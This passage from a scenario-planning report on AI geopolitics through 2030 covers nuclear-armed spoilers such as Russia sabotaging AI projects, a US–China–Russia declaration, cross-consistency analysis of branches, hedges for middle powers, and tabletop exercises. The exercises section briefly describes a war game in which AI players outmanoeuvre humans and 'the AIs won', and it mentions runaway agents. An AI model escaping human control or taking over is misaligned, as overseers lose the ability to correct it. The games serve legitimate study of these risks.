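More watchers also make false alarms more likely. If each has an independent 5% chance per year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attacking it, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 14% with three watchers. A country might instead leave the attack to others, and Russia would have good reason to let China take the risk. That would mean fewer attacks but a weaker deterrent.

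An agreement between the United States and China might not satisfy Russia. Russia might accept a cap on training, which would stop both countries from pulling further ahead, but a joint project to build superintelligence would leave it facing two superior powers. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore looks least reliable for deterring Russia, which has the least AI to lose.

### Russia's AI capacity and its dependence on China

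In November 2026 Putin claimed that Russia had "global advantages" in AI and linked them to its energy supplies, according to TASS's *Russia has global advantages in AI development sphere*. Russia has enough electricity for large data centres but not enough chips to fill them, and sanctions limit what it can buy. The Chervonenkis supercomputer dates from 2021, and Russia has probably smuggled in better chips since, but it would need a great many to reach the frontier.

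Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026) reports that he has since told a conference that having the latest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. He also called for Russian models, to avoid a situation where "someone presses a button and everything stops working". If he believes what he said about superiority, he should see less reason to attack an AI leader's data centres. But Russia is far behind in AI, so he would probably say this whatever he believed.

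China is Russia's obvious supplier, but the relationship is very unequal, as Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's. Key4biz's *Xi e Putin fanno squadra su AI e piattaforme digitali* reports that when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, China announced no specific agreements on chips, data centres or cloud services. Chinese developers can't get enough chips, so Beijing may have few to spare. Russia can still download China's open-weight models, which are only months behind the frontier.

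This dependence makes a Russian attack on Chinese AI much less likely than one on American AI. It also gives Beijing some power to restrain Moscow, though Beijing may not want to use it if the target is American.

### Russia's record of sabotage and threats

Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, including to companies in Russia. They also blame Russia for a cyberattack that cut off customers of the satellite company Viasat across Europe an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 firebombs in parcels ignited at courier depots in Germany and Britain, and investigators suspected Russian intelligence.

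The evidence on cables is weaker. Finland seized the *Eagle S*, a tanker carrying Russian oil, after its anchor apparently damaged a power cable and several data cables in December 2024. The crew denied doing it on purpose, and a Finnish court dismissed the case in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Other Baltic cable breaks may well have been accidents.

Western governments mostly responded to these incidents with sanctions, criminal charges and expulsions. A Russian planner could reasonably conclude that deniable sabotage draws only mild retaliation, the condition under which the spoiler in the example starts hacking.

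Russia's record on nuclear threats is more reassuring. Putin put his nuclear forces on alert in February 2022 and loosened the official conditions for using them in 2024. The threats probably delayed some Western weapons deliveries to Ukraine but didn't stop them. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed several of Russia's strategic bombers, which are part of its nuclear force, and Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons. This suggests that Russia won't treat every attack on its deterrent as a reason for nuclear war, although losing a few bombers is far less serious than losing the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

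### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the text they agreed. It has four points:

- The three countries will work to reform the United Nations.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined fuel.
- They think the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.
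- They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation.

The declaration doesn't mention AI. According to the Russian state agency Prime, Putin said afterwards that all three leaders had agreed that some uses of AI needed attention for security reasons. Before the meeting, the Bulgarian website Pogled.info cited a South China Morning Post report that the leaders would discuss limits on AI in nuclear command. If they did, they published nothing about it. Russia was not part of the understanding between Xi and Biden on human control of nuclear weapons.

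*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three countries' nuclear dialogue has no timetable, and that Putin conceded nobody would be forced to comply with the leaders' decisions. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

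The dialogue could still be useful for AI because it is the only planned forum where Russia could tell both leading AI powers what would make it fear for its second-strike capability, and hear their assurances. But planners should give it little weight until the governments set a date.

### The other nuclear-armed states

North Korea is the most likely spoiler after Russia. Its arsenal is small enough that an enemy could destroy most of it after a partly successful search, and a 2022 law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its command system. Its vice foreign minister called denuclearisation a "pipedream" (Regan, 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*). North Korea also has skilled hackers and is more likely to steal AI than to try to stop it. The FBI blamed its hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025.

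Pakistan's nuclear deterrent is aimed at India. Pakistan would worry most if an American company or the US government gave India AI that could find Pakistani launchers, and it would probably ask China for help before attacking anyone's data centre. India is a possible partner for the United States and has attracted large American data centre investments, but it could unintentionally frighten Pakistan by adopting American AI for surveillance.

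Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, has more experience of preventive attacks than any other state. It bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a Syrian one in 2007 and Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme after the 1981 raid, so destroying a visible project can make a government more determined to build a hidden one. Israel is a close American partner and would be much more likely to attack a hostile neighbour's AI project than an American one.

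Britain and France are partners of the United States, and neither has much reason to sabotage it. Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, and its AI Security Institute tests American models. France has a fully independent deterrent and its own AI company, Mistral, so it can more easily refuse American terms. Each country normally keeps at least one missile submarine at sea. If AI helped Russia or China track submarines, finding one boat could let them destroy most of either country's ability to retaliate. Britain and France therefore share potential spoilers' worry that AI could undermine their deterrents, but they would probably respond with quieter submarines and diplomacy.

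### Score sheet for nuclear spoilers

This branch occurs if, by the end of 2030, a nuclear-armed state other than the United States or China deliberately interrupts frontier AI development or advanced chip production for at least a month, or openly threatens to use force to stop either. Espionage doesn't count, because planners should assume it is already happening.

Suppose a frontier company spends $100 million on backup power and on protected copies of its models at other sites. If this scenario has a 5% chance of happening, the backups would have to save $2 billion when it does to break even. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion, and if its equipment lasts five years, each idle year wastes $10 billion. Saving $2 billion would mean avoiding about ten weeks of idleness at one such site. Serious sabotage could plausibly idle a site for that long, and the backups would also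 help in a storm. The warning times are rough judgements.

| Entry | Middle-power government | Frontier AI company | Official in Washington or Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | No forecast found | No forecast found | No forecast found |
| Decisions changed | Guard cables and chip factories; agree with allies on how to answer deniable sabotage | Keep protected copies of models at several sites; plan for losing a site's power | Raise AI in the nuclear dialogue; promise not to use AI against others' second strikes; improve attribution before retaliating |
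| Cost of the hedge | Moderate for patrols and repair ships | Low for copies; moderate for backup power | Low for talks; very high for moving data centres underground |
| Signposts | Several cables or power lines fail near AI sites: days to weeks before worse attacks, if any warning at all | Intruders try to damage training runs instead of copying models: weeks to months | Russia says publicly that an AI project threatens its deterrent: months. A state automates part of its launch system: possibly no public warning |

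## How these futures combine, and which few to write

Russia could threaten American data centres during a blockade of Taiwan while Congress and the president fight in court over chip exports. That would combine three of the nine branches. Nearly all of them can overlap like this, so a planner who writes a separate scenario for each will miss how they change one another.

### Which branches can coexist

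Cross-consistency assessment is the stage of morphological analysis that removes impossible combinations. Analysts list the possible states of each factor, compare them two at a time and strike out pairs that can't coexist, along with every combination containing such a pair. A model of Swedish rescue services in Ritchey's *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015) has five factors and 768 combinations but needs at most 144 comparisons. Ritchey reports in *General Morphological Analysis* (2022) that the method can remove 90% or even 99% of combinations.

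Some pairs are logically contradictory. Sweden couldn't build bomb shelters only in its largest cities and also give everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with experience, as a plan to prevent earthquakes would. Analysts can also strike out pairs they consider wrong or unwise, but they should label these clearly, because otherwise a ministry could delete any future it disliked.

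It is easy to rule out too many futures, because with nine yes-or-no factors, treating two answers as incompatible removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) ruled out worlds with no multilateral safety agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, because its staff thought the last two conditions contradicted each other. But a Chinese company with a year's lead would meet both, so CFG also removed futures in which China is clearly ahead.

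The matrix below applies the method to the nine branches, as their score sheets define them. "Yes" means both branches in a pair can be under way at the same time, and "partly" means only some versions of them can.

| | Joint governance | Supplier leverage | Joint building or regulation | Decentralised training | Company power | American division | Chinese division | Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
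| Supplier leverage | yes | | | | | | | |
| Joint building or regulation | partly | yes | | | | | | |
| Decentralised training | yes | yes | yes | | | | | |
| Company power | partly | yes | yes | yes | | | | |
| American division | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| Chinese division | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Taiwan crisis | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
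| Nuclear spoilers | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

None of the 36 pairs is impossible in every version. Four of the five doubtful ones involve joint governance:

- With joint building or regulation: middle powers could share a testing rule under a US–China cap, but they couldn't train a model above the cap unless they stayed outside it.
- With company power: companies could agree on a stricter limit than the cap. A pact merely to obey the cap wouldn't count, because governments would already require it.
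- With American division: states could still block data centres. If Congress stopped the president from enforcing the cap, though, it wouldn't be in force.
- With a Taiwan crisis: an accommodation could be part of the same bargain as a cap. A blockade would probably keep each side's inspectors out, though Washington and Moscow signed their 1972 missile limits less than three weeks after the United States began mining North Vietnam's harbours, which Soviet ships were using.

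The fifth is jointly building a frontier model during a Taiwan crisis. The model would need about three million new chips, which a blockade would cut off, but a shared testing rule wouldn't require any new chips.

In one surprising "yes" cell, a strict cap like MIRI's would make the decentralised branch much more likely, because it would limit companies to a size that networks can nearly reach already.

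Two branches are also more likely to occur together if one helps to cause the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joint governance has a 5% chance and supplier leverage 10%. If they were unrelated, the chance of both would be 0.5%. If a US–China deal raised the chance of a supplier's threat to 50%, the chance of both would be 2.5%, five times as high. Ritchey keeps cause and effect out of the matrix, so planners must work out these links separately. The next three chains trace them for combinations that a planner would probably miss by studying one branch at a time.

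### A US–China cap that unites the middle powers

After a serious accident, Washington and Beijing agree to cap AI training in every country without consulting other governments. To enforce the cap, they need sales records from foreign chip factories and toolmakers.

The suppliers can now threaten to withhold their records, without which neither superpower can be confident that the other is complying. Withholding records would cost them almost nothing, while refusing to sell memory or machines would cost them billions. They could use this threat to demand a say in the rules, and they could also offer to help with verification. CFG's *AI Preparedness* proposes that Europe develop hardware tracking and tamper-evident logs so that it can verify agreements as a trusted third party.

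The coalition would be most fragile just after it formed. The two powers could impose tariffs together, and a country punished by one could no longer turn to the other for help. Some governments might welcome the cap and not want to put it at risk. But a supplier that expects this chain of events should decide what it wants in exchange for its records before it starts sharing them, because other governments will soon treat the sharing as routine.

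### A blockade that raises the value of memory and old chips

When a blockade stops Taiwan's packaging plants, South Korean memory piles up because few factories elsewhere can join it to processors. Seoul's leverage therefore falls for some months, then rises again as Samsung, Intel, Huawei and plants in Arizona expand their packaging and need that memory. The American lead would probably last if Seoul refused to supply Huawei, but with Korean memory China could match what remained of Nvidia's production within a couple of years.

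Both superpowers would press South Korea hard. China could threaten its shipping and the factories its companies run in China, while Washington could remind it that it relies on the United States for defense against North Korea. Seoul would probably side with Washington, but it could demand more in return than at any other time.

Existing chips would matter more too. On the earlier estimates, countries other than the United States and China will have the equivalent of about 9.5 million H100s at the end of 2026. If they bought no more in 2027, their share of the world's compute would fall to about 7% in a normal year, but would be about 15% in a year when 90% of new chips were lost. American cloud companies own many of these chips, so the host governments would have to decide whether to requisition them, and they would need the legal power to do so in place before the crisis. This chain of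 events would stop if the blockade ended within a few months, while buyers still had stocks.

### An agreement Washington can't carry out

The US president signs a compute declaration with Xi. Under it, American companies will list their large data centres and admit inspectors, and China will do the same in return for better chips. The president can do this without the Senate, but he needs Congress to pay the inspectors and to let them into private buildings. Congress refuses, and it has already made the limits on chip exports permanent, so China has handed over its list and received nothing in return.

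AI companies have reasons to rescue the deal. Several have asked for international limits, and some already give access to outside evaluators. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so if they gave an auditor their records, the Chinese government would learn much of what it wanted to know. California's new verifiers could check the figures.

Companies can supply information this way, but they can't supply the chips China was promised, and a new order from Washington could stop the disclosures. A company that negotiated directly with Beijing might also break the Logan Act of 1799, which bars private Americans from unauthorised dealings with foreign governments over disputes with the United States. No court has convicted anyone under it, however. Beijing might accept voluntary records for a year or two while it waited for a new president or Congress. A foreign government dealing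 with a divided Washington should therefore ask for commitments that companies can fulfil by themselves, and give up little in exchange for commitments they can't.

### Choosing a small set

For its first AI scenarios, Britain's Government Office for Science combined five uncertainties into 32 futures, removed the incoherent ones to leave 13, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative. Its update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), assumes that the British government does nothing new, so that officials can test policies against each scenario. It also warns that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios.

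To choose which scenarios to write, a planner can list the ways the current plan could fail, pick the scenario that exposes the most failures, and then keep adding the scenario that exposes the most new failures. Choosing for diversity is also reasonable, but five very different stories may all expose the same weakness. The table applies the first method to a medium-sized country that rents its AI from an American company.

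| Failure in the current plan | US–China race | Cap and coalition | Blockade | Divided Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foreign AI service stops | yes | | yes | |
| New chips don't arrive | | | yes | |
| Nobody warns the government of an incident | | | | yes |
| Officials can't judge a model's risks | | yes | | yes |
| A partner doesn't carry out an agreement | | | | yes |
| Foreign inspectors limit its data centres | | yes | | |

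The divided Washington scenario comes first because it exposes three of the six failures. The blockade adds two more and the cap adds the last one, so these three scenarios cover all six. The race adds none. A planner with real data should weight each failure by the loss it would cause and by how likely the scenario is. Otherwise, a scenario that exposes many minor failures could rank first.

### Hedges that pay in several branches

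CFG looked for policies that work in all five of its scenarios. It started with more than 40 options, had evaluators rate their urgency, feasibility and performance in each scenario, and kept 20. It marks six of these as very urgent, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and speeding up permits for data centres.

These ideas are sensible, but they are robust only across the futures that CFG tested, in which China's internal divisions and nuclear spoilers hardly appear. CFG also says that governments shouldn't pick single items from the list of 20, because many depend on others. Adopting the whole list would be a much more expensive hedge than adopting one item.

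Four smaller hedges recur in the score sheets. Stored compute, meaning chips and open models under a country's own control, helps after an American ban, a Taiwan blockade or sabotage. Contracts for access to foreign models help when a company changes its terms, though a government order can override them. Incident reporting helps with runaway agents and cyberattacks, whoever is behind them. Evaluation staff help under a training cap, a shared testing rule or a company pact, because each requires someone who can judge a model without relying on its maker.

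Planners who assess branches separately will undervalue such hedges. If *pᵢ* is the chance of branch *i*, *Sᵢ* what the hedge saves in it, and *C* the cost, which the planner now pays in every case, then:

planning value = Σ *pᵢSᵢ* − *C*

In this invented example, each hedge costs $100 million. The last two columns give the savings in millions of dollars.

| Branch | Chance | Reserve of chips | Evaluation staff |
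|---|---|---|---|
| Joint governance | 5% | 0 | 600 |
| American division | 20% | 0 | 300 |
| Taiwan crisis | 10% | 1,200 | 100 |
| Company power | 5% | 0 | 800 |
| Expected savings | | 120 | 140 |
| Planning value | | 20 | 40 |

The evaluation staff are worth twice as much as the chips, but they save at most an expected $60 million in any single branch, which is not enough to justify hiring them. If a ministry gave each branch to a different team, every team could decide against hiring them.

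Adding up the savings from each branch can count the same loss twice, because branches overlap. Suppose company power occurs only when the United States is divided, as in the last chain, and the staff then save $800 million in total instead of $1,100 million. Their planning value falls to $25 million, still slightly above that of the chips. In the original table, the chips, a single-purpose hedge, become the better choice if the chance of a Taiwan crisis rises above about 12%. Both hedges have positive value, so a government that can afford them should buy both.

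### Exercises that give other players moves

Tabletop exercises can test such chains, because the players may do things the writer didn't expect. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that its organisers have run hundreds of these exercises. But in RAND's games the players act as the US National Security Council's committee of senior officials, so the organisers decide what foreign governments do.

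In the game Intelligence Rising, companies make their own moves, with players running either the American or Chinese government or a developer such as Alphabet, Microsoft or Baidu. Its facilitators ran 43 games over four years, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Players often reached international agreements and then struggled to keep them, and corporate and national interests frequently clashed. These results give some support to the chain in which Washington signs a deal it can't carry out.

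The AI Futures Project, whose team wrote *AI 2027* after about 25 exercises, also gives seats in its games to Europe, AI companies and the AI itself. A participant described two games. In one, a cautious American government led a pause, and humans easily kept control. China couldn't persuade even Brazil to back its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose Washington. In the other, China was cautious but had nothing to offer an American government that wouldn't slow down, and the AIs won. The first game is evidence against the idea that a cap would unite the middle powers, though Brazil doesn't supply anything that chip factories depend on.

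The most useful evidence on middle powers comes from three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members responding to criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional model the government had funded, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival published an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's maker no longer helped. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis at all, had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and found international negotiations too slow. The priorities they identified included independent evaluators and better reporting from developers, which supports two of the four shared hedges.

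Including more kinds of players doesn't guarantee that they will influence events. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played a game in Warsaw about advanced AI, and great-power moves and food shortages repeatedly overrode their campaigns.

All this evidence has the limits of war games. Organisers decide on the spot whether an unusual move works, so a result may reflect their beliefs more than what would really happen. The AI is also hard to play realistically, and Adler points out in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that his plans as the AI were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. Forty-three games with the same rules are far from 43 independent tests.

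A game's starting date may matter most for middle powers. The AI Futures game in which China was cautious began about nine months before superintelligence. Losing ASML's maintenance would take longer than that to hurt Chinese chip factories, so a Dutch player could have threatened to withdraw it on the first turn without having any effect before the game ended. To find out what suppliers can do, organisers would need to start the game two or three years earlier and give South Korea and the Netherlands their own players.
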